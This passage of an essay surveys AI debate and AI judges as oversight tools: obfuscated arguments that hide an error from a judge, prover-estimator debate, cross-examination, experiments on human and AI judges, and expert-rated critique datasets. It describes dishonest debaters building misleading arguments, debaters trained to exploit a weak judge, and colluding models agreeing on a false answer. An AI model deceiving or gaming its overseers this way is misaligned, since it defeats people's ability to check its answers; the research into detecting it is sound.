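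Most of the experiments on persuasion can't show whether people weigh comparisons correctly, because there is no correct answer to check their responses against. If approval of American policy falls by 18 points, nobody can say whether it should have fallen by 5 or by 30. The medical puzzle does have a correct answer, and Gentner and colleagues knew which of their stories shared a plot because they had written them that way. But people in neither experiment had to judge how far a failed parallel should lower their confidence in an argument.

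Researchers could test this with arguments from logic, such as the invalid one about Reno, which a parallel refutes, and the valid one about rain, which a parallel only seems to refute. People who lost equal confidence in both would be reacting to the mere presence of a parallel. The same test would be harder to run on arguments that allow exceptions, but researchers could use forecasts or court cases whose outcomes they knew and the participants didn't.

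None of these experiments used arguments about AI risk, which may be harder to judge than stories about hawks. Gentner and colleagues describe a study by Reed that asked people how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another. People sometimes rated a problem that only looked similar as more useful than one that worked the same way. In a study by Novick, surface similarities often misled both expert and novice mathematicians at first, but the experts rejected the bad matches more quickly. Most people who read about scheming are novices in machine learning. They may find it easier to compare an AI with a chimpanzee than to compare a scheming model with an overfitting one, although the overfitting parallel is much closer in form to the argument it attacks.

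## Can debate help a judge tell a good parallel from a bad one?

A judge who knows little about neural networks may be unable to tell whether scheming resembles overfitting. In a debate, one AI attacks the parallel and the other defends it. This helps the judge only if the debater who is right can show why, and researchers have found arguments where this is very hard.

### Errors that neither debater can find

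Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played the AI systems. A dishonest debater, one who defended an answer they knew to be wrong, could often build an obfuscated argument. Both debaters knew its conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test showing that it does, without finding out what they are, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues:

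1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the two premises is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell which was false could find the factors by trying different values of *X* and narrowing the range, and factoring is far harder than running the test. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere, and the two complaints sound alike to a judge who can't follow either argument. Checking a few small steps doesn't help much, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

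Formal logic has a recipe for hiding an error this way. Suppose the conclusion *F* is false. The debater picks an unrelated statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if *A* is true, the "if" statement is the error, and otherwise *A* is. A debater who doesn't know whether *A* is true doesn't know which claim is wrong. The debater can use a variant of the trick to split each claim in two again and still leave exactly one error among the four. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding the error.

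Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so someone would probably have found any mistake in it. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two of them already had about 30 steps when they were less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

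### What a parallel gives the judge

The problem Barnes and Christiano describe seems to apply to parallels too, though they don't discuss them. A debater who offers a parallel claims that the other side's argument contains an error, without having to say where. A dishonest debater can do this to a sound argument. Massey's parallel about flying cats, for example, is aimed at a good argument about rain and a wet street. Most people can tell that this parallel is bad, but a weak judge of a technical debate may face one that is just as bad and much harder to recognize.

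Still, a parallel gives the judge a second argument to examine, which a bare complaint does not. In the RSA case, the honest debater could secretly multiply two large primes and show the judge only the result. Someone who didn't know the factors could pick an *X* and argue that this number has no factor below *X* and none above it, and only the honest debater could say which claim was false. The honest debater would then reveal the factors, showing the judge that this kind of argument can look faultless when its conclusion is false. The dishonest debater couldn't do the same to the honest proof, because that would require a number for which the test gives the wrong answer, and no such number exists if the test is reliable.

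This parallel works because it copies the way the dishonest debater supports the premises. Copying only the logical form would not expose the fault, since the form is valid and the fault is in a premise. In subjects less clear-cut than arithmetic, the debaters could disagree about whether the parallel copies the support or only the form, and a dishonest debater could hide that disagreement in another long argument.

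### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Before they ran into obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano had adopted several rules against simpler tricks. One of them, cross-examination, deals with debaters who use a vague phrase early on and later give it whatever meaning suits them. The organisers save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no record of what was said afterwards. If its answers conflict with what the debater now says, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle the details of its argument early, when the opponent can attack them, or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so in their debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead.

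Cross-examination could also test a claimed relevant difference, although Barnes and Christiano don't propose this use. Suppose an AI debater defends Podhoretz's argument that marijuana leads to heroin, and the opponent brings up water. The debater answers that water is different because practically everybody drinks it. The opponent could then ask a copy of the debater, saved before anyone mentioned water, whether the argument would still work if practically everybody smoked marijuana. If the copy says yes, the debater can't rely on how common water-drinking is. If the copy says no, the difference was part of the argument from the start, and the judge should take it more seriously.

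The same method could test the case for AI risk against Grace's parallel about corporations. The opponent would ask an earlier copy of the defender whether that case depends on AI systems having no human staff who might object to a disastrous plan.

A debater who changes an answer may still be honest, since people often notice what an argument relies on only after hearing a parallel. Cross-examination also can't solve the obfuscated argument problem, because a debater who doesn't know where the error is can say so consistently.

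### Making the prover find the mistake

Another of Barnes and Christiano's rules lets a debater express doubt about a combination of claims. In the RSA debate, the honest debater could express exactly what they know by giving a probability of 50 per cent that there is no factor smaller than *X*, and 0 per cent that, if so, there is no larger factor either. But if the same doubt were spread over an argument with a thousand steps, the honest debater might be 99.9 per cent confident in each step and the dishonest debater 100 per cent, and few judges could tell which figure was more accurate.

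Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, built a new kind of debate around such probabilities. It gives the two AI systems different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
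4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one simple enough for the human judge to decide.

In each round the judge also checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with the one it gave the larger claim. The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of an error and loses points for a wrong prediction. The points at stake more than double each round, so an error the prover exposes late in the debate counts for more than all the earlier rounds combined.

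In earlier forms of debate, an honest opponent had to find the flaw in a dishonest argument, whereas here a dishonest prover has to find a flaw in the estimator's probabilities. If the prover has hidden an error so well that even it can't find the error, it can't tell which probabilities are wrong, and its score will average about zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can achieve this without much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can earn a positive score, so the best strategy is to be honest.

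This works for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimator's probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be correct, and the estimator gives each a 99 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 37 per cent. Now suppose there are five independent pieces of evidence, each 90 per cent likely to be sound, and any three are enough. The chance that at least three are sound is about 99 per cent. A prover with only the 100-step argument will lose even if its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes debate less useful but not less safe. (In July 2026 they corrected an error in their main theorem, which came from the way they had first defined stability.)

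Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a plainer account. In a reply, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The original problem was to distinguish such arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile. Rejecting both kinds is safe, but it also means rejecting ordinary proofs in which every step has to be right. Barnes has more hope of finding honest arguments that use several independent lines of evidence, or that follow the debaters' own understanding closely enough for them to know where a flaw would be.

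Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if human judges had a systematic bias, such as finding cheerful claims more probable. The prover writes the smaller claims, so it could word them to make the judge's opinions inconsistent. The estimator would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent itself. Irving agreed that bias is a big issue. In reply to a third reader, he said the results also assume the two systems know much the same things, so that the prover can't hide a flaw it knows about.

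In this kind of debate, the estimator could treat a parallel as a reason to lower its probability for a step. That would suit most parallels, which deserve partial weight. But if judges regularly overrate parallels, Steiner's objection applies, because the prover could exploit that bias too. Several parallels also may not be independent evidence. "Water leads to heroin" and "primary school leads to prison" expose the same fault, so someone who can answer one can probably answer both.

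In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to follow these rules when answering questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no clear improvement, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. The prover often broke a claim into others that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, but they don't think the results refute the theory. Their models were small and struggled even to understand the task, so the results are weak evidence about what current systems could learn. They also didn't measure obfuscation.

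### Do people judge better after a debate?

Experiments on simpler forms of debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* contrasts two from 2024. Khan and colleagues hid a passage of text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Kenton and colleagues gave weak AI judges the same information as the debaters, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate had little or no advantage. Part of the benefit in Khan's setting may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence that the judge couldn't see.

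In a dispute about a parallel, the judge can read both arguments, as in Kenton's experiments, but may depend on the debaters for relevant facts. For instance, a judge who has never heard of Goldstein's poisoned networks can't easily tell whether networks can overfit badly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* took account of what judges believed beforehand. It used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

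| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but these judges finished less than eight points above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The contrast with consultancy is also smaller than the changes in scores suggest, because the people who heard a consultant happened to start ten points higher. The 507 participants were spread across five experiments, and only a fraction of them judged a debate alone.

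Judges did better when they voted as a group than when they judged alone, although discussing the debate before voting did not improve the results. Confident judgments were also correct more often. In a larger sample, 61 per cent of all judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those made with at least 85 per cent confidence. About a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

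Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied judges who already knew which answer an AI system favoured. They asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. The participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. Neither side replied to the other, so this was less than a full debate.

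The participants answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly. They would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting the model's answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong, which is when a judge most needs help. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

Recchia and colleagues also examined 72 conversations in which participants got the right answer although the model had first given the wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, had pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. This is some support for cross-examination, since people with no special training could find contradictions and use them. But the model was rather weak and wasn't trying to mislead them.

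These results suggest that a judge who already trusts one debater or one conclusion may not weigh the other side's parallel fairly. Showing the judge both sides might reduce this bias without removing it.

### When AI systems are the judges

Developers would need huge numbers of verdicts to train a model by debate, and AI judges are cheaper than people. As the table shows, debate improved GPT-5.2's answers and made Gemma's much worse. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant. The AI judges that did well began with much better answers than the people did, so they had less room to improve.

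The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. After reading the same debates, Claude Sonnet 4 moved toward its assigned belief in both cases. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 per cent with a false belief, but was still usually wrong. A judge that moves toward what it already believes would probably accept parallels that favour its own side and find differences in the others.

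*Humans Correct Their Judgments* suggests using people as judges, but people aren't always more accurate than AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, the AI judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a possible explanation for the mixed results. A strong AI model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and another copy criticised or endorsed it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers tested five pairs of models, comparing this method with consultancy, in which the judge heard only the proposer. Each judge's score reflected how well it recognised both right and wrong answers. In three pairs, debate raised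 the score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pair where debate did not help, the judge had checked the answer for itself in 82 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed after consultancy, but in only 31 per cent of those reviewed after debate. After debate, it mostly summarised the critic's objections instead. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models.

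The study doesn't mention parallels, but its programming tasks provide the closest evidence about them. A critic can refute a program by giving an input for which it produces the wrong result. Like a parallel, this shows that there is an error without showing where it is, and the judge can use it without understanding the whole program. But a parallel also requires the judge to decide whether the two arguments really work the same way, while a failed test clearly involves the program in question. A judge who only reports that "the critic says this proves too much" hasn't made that decision.

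In the same study, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as with the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Debates about parallels might depend more on later rebuttals, because the defender can't name a relevant difference until the critic has presented the parallel, and the critic then needs a chance to answer. The study can't settle this, because a critic who has found an input that breaks a program has little left to argue about.

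### Should the debaters cooperate instead?

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary debate with a collaborative alternative. They used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right, with much weaker models as judges. In the debate, each strong model had to defend its original answer. In the alternative, the two worked together to look for the crux, the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer.

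The judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time after a debate, 57.0 per cent after reading separate arguments from the two models, and 62.1 per cent after the models had worked together. Without any help they scored about 20 per cent.

Looking for the crux seems well suited to arguments by parallel, because the crux is often a single claimed difference between the two cases. In the dispute over scheming, for example, the two sides could agree that many harmful goals are possible and then concentrate on whether training favours schemers in the way it favours networks that generalise. A judge would find that easier than weighing two complete arguments.

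But with stronger judges the advantage disappeared, and debate did slightly better. The judges in this experiment also did very little judging, since the models nearly always agreed and one judge accepted the answer they agreed on at least 99.5 per cent of the time. Always trusting the better model would have scored about 65 per cent, slightly more than any of the methods. The experiment also assumed that the models were honestly trying to find the answer. If both had reason to deceive the judge, they could agree on a false answer.

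### Who has the last word?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate one another in pairs on 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. In some debates, both sides wrote each round at the same time. In others, they took turns, so the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying. When they took turns, the second debater won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings.

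Raising a parallel in the last turn would be an especially effective trick, because the opponent could not reply by naming a relevant difference. Similarly, a defender with the last word could claim a difference that nobody had time to test. Having both sides write their final statements at the same time removes the advantage of going last, but leaves both statements unanswered. A better rule might be to ban new parallels and new differences from the last round.

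Before the debates, Carro and colleagues put each question to the models several times and treated a model's usual answer as its belief. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for their beliefs than against them. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. On questions without agreed answers, however, it shows only that models argue better for what they seem to believe, and a model can sincerely believe in a bad parallel. The judge also chose the same side of a question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever debater argued for it, so the quality of the arguments may not have mattered much.

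### Has anyone tested parallels in debates?

No published experiment seems to sort AI debaters' arguments by type or compare debates with and without parallels, though a less prominent one may exist. Carro and colleagues come closest, having had another AI model compare individual arguments for relevance, clarity, use of evidence, and whether they attacked the opponent or defended the speaker's own position. Under that scheme, a fair parallel and a personal insult would both count as attacks.

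The general results can't fill this gap, because an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose that half the parallels in a set of debates are sound and half are not. If judges reach the right verdict 80 per cent of the time when the parallel is sound, but only 36 per cent when it isn't, their overall accuracy will be 58 per cent, the same score that would result if parallels made no difference. The human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments* scored almost exactly 58 per cent.

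Most of these experiments also used debaters that had not been trained to win debates, so they had little opportunity to learn what fools a particular judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* describes a study by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. It also reports that Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that training by debate produced less cheating of this kind than training on an AI judge's ratings alone. Neither result shows whether the debaters used parallels to win.

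Researchers could test this by writing pairs of debates that are identical except for one parallel, which is sound in one version and unsound in the other. If judges found both parallels equally persuasive, debate wouldn't be helping them tell the difference. The researchers could then let the opponent reply, or question an earlier copy of the debater, and see whether the judges got better at rejecting the unsound parallel without rejecting the sound one.

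## Can AI judges recognise a shared structure and rate an argument built on it?

To judge an argument by parallel, an AI system has to decide whether the parallel shares the target argument's structure, and then how much it weakens that argument. A system could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. Researchers can test the first with multiple-choice questions. Nobody has an answer key for how much a disputed parallel should count, so for the second they compare the AI's ratings with those of human experts.

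### Finding the matching argument

The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, includes questions that give a short argument and ask which of five others has the same structure or the same flaw. For example, a question might ask which argument has the same flaw as this invented one: "Every member of the choir can read music. Dana can read music, so Dana must be in the choir."

- **A.** Every member of the choir owns a black shirt. Omar is in the choir, so Omar owns a black shirt.
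- **B.** Every lighthouse on this coast is white. The tower on the headland is white, so it must be a lighthouse.
- **C.** Most members of the choir can read music. Priya is in the choir, so Priya can probably read music.
- **D.** No bat lays eggs. This animal lays eggs, so it isn't a bat.
- **E.** The choir sang badly last night, so every singer in it must have sung badly.

The answer is B. Like the argument about Dana, it infers that something belongs to a group because it has a feature that everything in the group has. A, C and E are closer in subject, but A is valid, C claims only what its premises support, and E makes the different mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. Someone who chose by subject would go wrong in the same way as the people in Gentner's experiments, who were reminded of old stories by the birds in them.

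B matches the argument about Dana but doesn't refute it, because B's conclusion that the tower is a lighthouse might be true. A critic would need a parallel whose conclusion everyone knows is false, such as "every whale lives in the sea, and herring live in the sea, so herring are whales." Exam questions are also easier than real disputes because their writers make sure exactly one option matches. In the dispute over scheming, the two sides disagree about which features of the counting argument a parallel has to copy.

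ReClor, a dataset of admission-test questions, labels structure questions and flaw questions separately, so researchers can look for weaknesses that don't show in an overall score. A high score wouldn't be surprising, since AI models have improved fastest at tasks with answers that are easy to check. It would be weaker evidence that a model can judge parallels in philosophy or AI risk. Old exam questions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

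A tester can get round that by changing the subject and keeping the structure, for example by replacing the choir with a chess club. The right answer should stay the same. It also helps to keep the subject and change the structure. If *only* members of the choir can read music, Dana must be in it. A judge that relied on the general look of the argument would probably miss this one-word change.

### A model that misread an argument

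For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate arguments about questions that have no answer key. They chose to have arguments rated rather than conclusions because people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that a particular objection to it is good. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, called positions, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. AI models wrote about half of the critiques.

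One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. A parallel makes the mistake easier to see, since "Aunt Dahlia believes that the Moon is made of cheese" is not a claim about what the Moon is made of. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time, gave it 0.9 and praised its precision.

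Another critique puts the moral claim in the second premise, because if everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1. The two critiques look very similar, and a judge can tell them apart only by working out what each premise commits the speaker to.

Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict with little reasoning. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes. Newer models do better on the dataset as a whole.

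### Centrality times strength

The experts followed a detailed rubric that defines centrality as how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and strength as how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much of the position the critique refutes.

For example, suppose someone thinks that *X* and *Y* each have a 50 per cent chance of being true, independently, and that either would be enough to establish *Z*. The probability of *Z* is then 75 per cent. If *X* were false, it would fall by a third, to 50 per cent, so a critique of *X* has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of *X*, its strength is 0.5, and multiplying centrality by strength gives 1/6. Calculating the effect directly gives the same result, since the probability of *Z* falls from 75 to 62.5 per cent, a reduction of one sixth.

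The experts also scored each critique on correctness, clarity, the amount of irrelevant material and whether it kept to one issue. The overall score starts as the product of centrality and strength, which the rater then adjusts for things like insight and errors.

This scheme suits parallels in one important way. When the position is an argument, the rubric measures how much of the argument's support a critique removes, not how improbable its conclusion becomes. Heidelberger's reply about water could therefore get full marks even if marijuana does lead to heroin.

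### The case of the missing legs

One critique in the dataset argues from similar cases. It attacks the position that a lack of money reduces people's ability to use their freedom but not the freedom itself, because people lose freedom only when someone else actively interferes.

The critique compares two people. One was born without legs, and the other was born with legs but had them removed immediately by a government that does this to babies chosen at random. Both live with the same limitation for almost their whole lives, and the second may not know that they ever had legs. The critique calls it odd to say that the first person is free to walk and the second isn't. It concludes that freedom depends on a person's situation and not on how they got into it, so a lack of money can reduce freedom too.

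| Expert | Centrality | Strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Alexander Kastner | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chi Nguyen | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

All four experts thought that the critique attacked something essential, and all found it clear. They disagreed about how much it proved.

A defender of the position can point out that a government acted against only one of the two people. Under the position, this difference is what matters, so the critic can't just assume that it doesn't. The critic has tried to make it seem unimportant by keeping everything else the same.

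The defender could also answer with a parallel. If two people lose their bicycles, one to a flood and the other to a thief, they end up in the same state, but only one was robbed. So two people in the same state can differ in ways we care about. The critic could reply that robbery is an event in someone's past, whereas freedom seems to be about what a person can do now. Whether freedom depends only on what a person can do now is the original question, and a reader's answer will depend a good deal on how odd they found the case of the legs.

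This critique was one of 52 that four to six experts rated separately and then discussed for seven or eight hours. They settled most of their large disagreements, so that no two raters differed by more than 0.3 on those critiques. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how convincing the example in this critique was. Raters of another critique disagreed about its conclusion but largely agreed about its strength. This suggests that judges don't always rate arguments by their conclusions, though it is only one critique.

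The disagreement about the legs makes it hard to say what an AI judge should have answered. Cooper and colleagues ranked models in 2025 by comparing their ratings with Emery Cooper's alone, so a model that gave this critique 0.70, as two experts did, would have been marked as 0.35 too high. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that a later score uses the average of the experts' ratings. For this critique, the average is about 0.63.

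### Does a rubric that asks for specific flaws penalise parallels?

Under the rubric, a critique "needs to point out specific flaws in the position" to get a high score for strength. This could count against parallels, which often show that an argument fails without showing where, as Mackie's parallel of the general did for Sidgwick's argument about God.

In context, the rule is aimed at complaints that fit any argument, such as "The position does not justify its claims". Heidelberger's reply applies only to arguments that reason as Podhoretz did. A sensible rater could therefore count "this reasoning also proves that water leads to heroin" as a specific flaw, though a hurried or literal-minded rater, human or AI, might not.

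Two other instructions may matter more. If a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This favours the defender when parallels are hardest to judge, because an arguer who is vague about what the argument relies on leaves several readings open. A critic who refutes the strict version of the counting argument could get a low score because the refutation doesn't apply to a vaguer version. Raters should also lower a critique's strength somewhat if a small and obvious change to the position would avoid it. Podhoretz could have repaired his argument by comparing marijuana smokers with people who don't smoke it. That would have been a large change because he would have needed new evidence, but a rater might see it as just adding a sentence.

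These instructions aren't unreasonable, since a judge who wants to know whether a position is worth believing should consider its best plausible version. But a debate judge usually wants to know whether the argument actually presented works, and a sound parallel deserves more credit on that question.

In their main comparison, Cooper and colleagues gave the models a simple prompt that left out the line about specific flaws. They asked the models how big a problem the critique was for the argument, and then about the critique's insight, clarity and errors. Any bias from the omitted line would therefore enter through the human ratings, and a model trained to match those ratings could learn it.

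Cooper and colleagues don't report separate results for parallels, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by writing two versions of each critique in a set, one that names the faulty step and one that gives only a parallel. If raters agreed that both versions refuted the position but scored the parallel lower, the rubric or the raters would be undervaluing it.

### How close are AI judges to the experts?

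Cooper and colleagues tested whether models could rank critiques of the same position correctly. If the expert rates two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, a model that rates the worse one higher has an error of 0.7, one that rates them equally has an error of 0.35, and one that rates the better one higher has no error. Mistakes about critiques that the expert rates nearly equally therefore add little error.

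GPT-5 had the lowest average error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. A random judge's error is about half of the total difference between critiques, so the total must be about 0.346, and GPT-5's error was about 23 per cent of it. Claude Opus 4.1 was close behind with an error of 0.090, and the weakest models did no better than chance. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, slightly improving Claude Opus 4.1 and slightly worsening Claude Sonnet 4. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

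Ranking two critiques is easier than scoring each one accurately. A judge could correctly prefer a sound parallel to an unsound one and still think both were devastating. Cooper and colleagues therefore also measured how far a model's scores were from Emery Cooper's first ratings. Half of this measure is the difference in overall scores, and most of the rest comes from correctness, clarity, and the product of centrality and strength. The table compares GPT-5 with three experts other than Cooper on the critiques each expert rated.

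| Second expert | Critiques rated | Expert's average error | GPT-5's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's errors were about 30 to 50 per cent larger than the experts'. When Cooper and colleagues used squared errors, which give large errors extra weight, only a few leading models beat a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score of a little over 0.3. This is partly because a model can rank critiques sensibly and still give scores that are too extreme. Such scores are a serious fault when judging parallels, which usually deserve partial weight.

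The experts aren't a perfect standard either, because several of them work together and Emery Cooper rated almost everything. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. If the raters shared an opinion about AI risk that affected their scores, the ratings of a model that agreed with them would reflect that opinion too.

The dataset has since grown and is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because human ratings are noisy. They put the best models well below 85 in August 2026, but expected them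 to start approaching it in about a year.

The index combines LMCA with two other tests. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated maximum of about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. One of the other tests, on decision theory, is nearly solved, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98 per cent of the questions correctly.

The remaining test checks whether copies of a model give consistent answers. For example, one copy estimates the probability of *A* and another estimates the probability of *A* and *B* together, which can't be higher. The best models still score well below the maximum on this test too. Judging parallels requires similar consistency, so a researcher could extend the test by having one copy rate an argument about AI systems and another rate the same argument about corporations. If the ratings differed, the model should be able to name a relevant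 difference between AI systems and corporations that explains why.

### Weak critiques that sound strong

A judge that ranks most critiques correctly might still overrate bad ones that are well written. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on LMCA critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or less. The table shows how the model rated them before and after training on other critiques with expert ratings.

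| Who wrote the weak critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model gave high scores to nearly worthless critiques, especially those written by AI. Fluent or confident writing may have raised the scores. But Cooper and colleagues had used AI judges to help choose which AI-written critiques to include, and deliberately kept some that the judges overrated. That would make the AI-written ones unusually likely to be overrated, whatever their style.

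Because of this selection, the 29 per cent is probably too high for ordinary AI-written critiques. It may be a better estimate for debate, where training would select much more strongly for whatever persuades the judge.

The researchers also reworded the critiques to see whether the scores depended on their phrasing. The scores hardly changed, even before training, which is some evidence that the model wasn't reacting to specific wording. It could still have been reacting to something the rewording left unchanged, such as how confidently the critique makes its point.

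Rewording an argument also changes it less than moving it from a choir to a chess club. A paraphrase of Heidelberger's reply is still about water, so a judge who gives both versions the same score may not have noticed the structure. A stricter test would replace water with bread, which shouldn't change the score. A second version would keep water but have the critic say that many people drink water and never take heroin. The score should then fall, because that statement is true but doesn't copy Podhoretz's reasoning.

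Training on a few hundred examples rated by experts closed about half of the gap between the small model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement also held for reworded critiques but was less reliable for Mandarin translations. In a follow-up on part of the data, longer training about halved the small model's ranking errors in English and nearly halved them in Mandarin. The researchers expect that training other models to score well with such a judge would expose its remaining weaknesses, but they haven't tested this yet.

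In the same research, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050, compared with 0.100 for the untrained small model. GPT-5's error of 0.080 came from an earlier version of the dataset, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the general improvement.

A judge can also resist rhetoric by naming the fallacy in an argument. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 tasks from older research on argument, including detecting personal attacks and choosing which of 13 fallacies an argument commits. On the group of tasks that includes these two, a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.29 out of a perfect 1. Most of the models tested were small or old, so the result is a poor guide to what the best judges can do now.

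Even a correct label wouldn't show how much weight a reply deserves. A personal attack can be relevant, as the remark about tobacco funding was, and a charge of double standards can contain a sound parallel.

A judge's own explanation may not be a good guide to whether it understood the argument. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports a gap between how well language models keep up a dialogue and how well they comprehend it. Claude Opus 4's review of the Aunt Dahlia critique, for example, was orderly and detailed but wrong about the main point.

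### Judging research proposals

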